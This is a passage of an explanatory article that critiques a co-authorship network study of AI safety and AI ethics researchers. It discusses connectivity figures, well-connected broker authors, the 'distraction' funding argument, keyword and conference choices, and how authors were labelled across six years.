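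The gap was smaller on their other measures. Within five co-authorship steps, 16.9 percent of pairs made up of one ethics researcher and one safety researcher were connected, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were random. But only 15.0 percent of pairs within ethics were connected. By this measure, ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

The study also emphasizes that a few well-connected people connect the two fields. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between the communities. With random labels the figure was 52.9 percent, so most of this dependence comes from the structure of the co-authorship network as a whole rather than the division between safety and ethics.

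Even a complete separation between the two communities would not show that they compete for money. Researchers who rarely write papers together may have different funders, and close colleagues may compete for the same grant. The two AI communities largely have separate funders, which makes direct competition less likely. Roytburg and Miller mention the distraction argument as one possible reason for the division, but they don't judge whether it is correct, and their data include no information on grants.

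The safety and ethics groups also don't match future and present harms. The safety keywords include "jailbreaking", "explainability" and "guardrails", which often concern systems already in use. The instructions to Gemini gave a method for making language models produce less harmful content as an example of safety research. Nearly equal numbers of safety and ethics papers therefore don't mean equal effort on present harms and future catastrophe. The choice of conferences also affects the counts. Two that specialize in ethics supplied 1,349 of the papers, while the one devoted to secure and trustworthy machine learning supplied 112.

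If research effort shifted as the distraction hypothesis predicts, individual careers would show it. For example, a researcher might have written about bias in 2021 and switched to loss of control in 2025. But the study combines each author's papers from all six years, so she would get the same "mixed" label as someone who had worked on both subjects throughout. That label applies to 2,328 authors, just over half of those with at least two papers.
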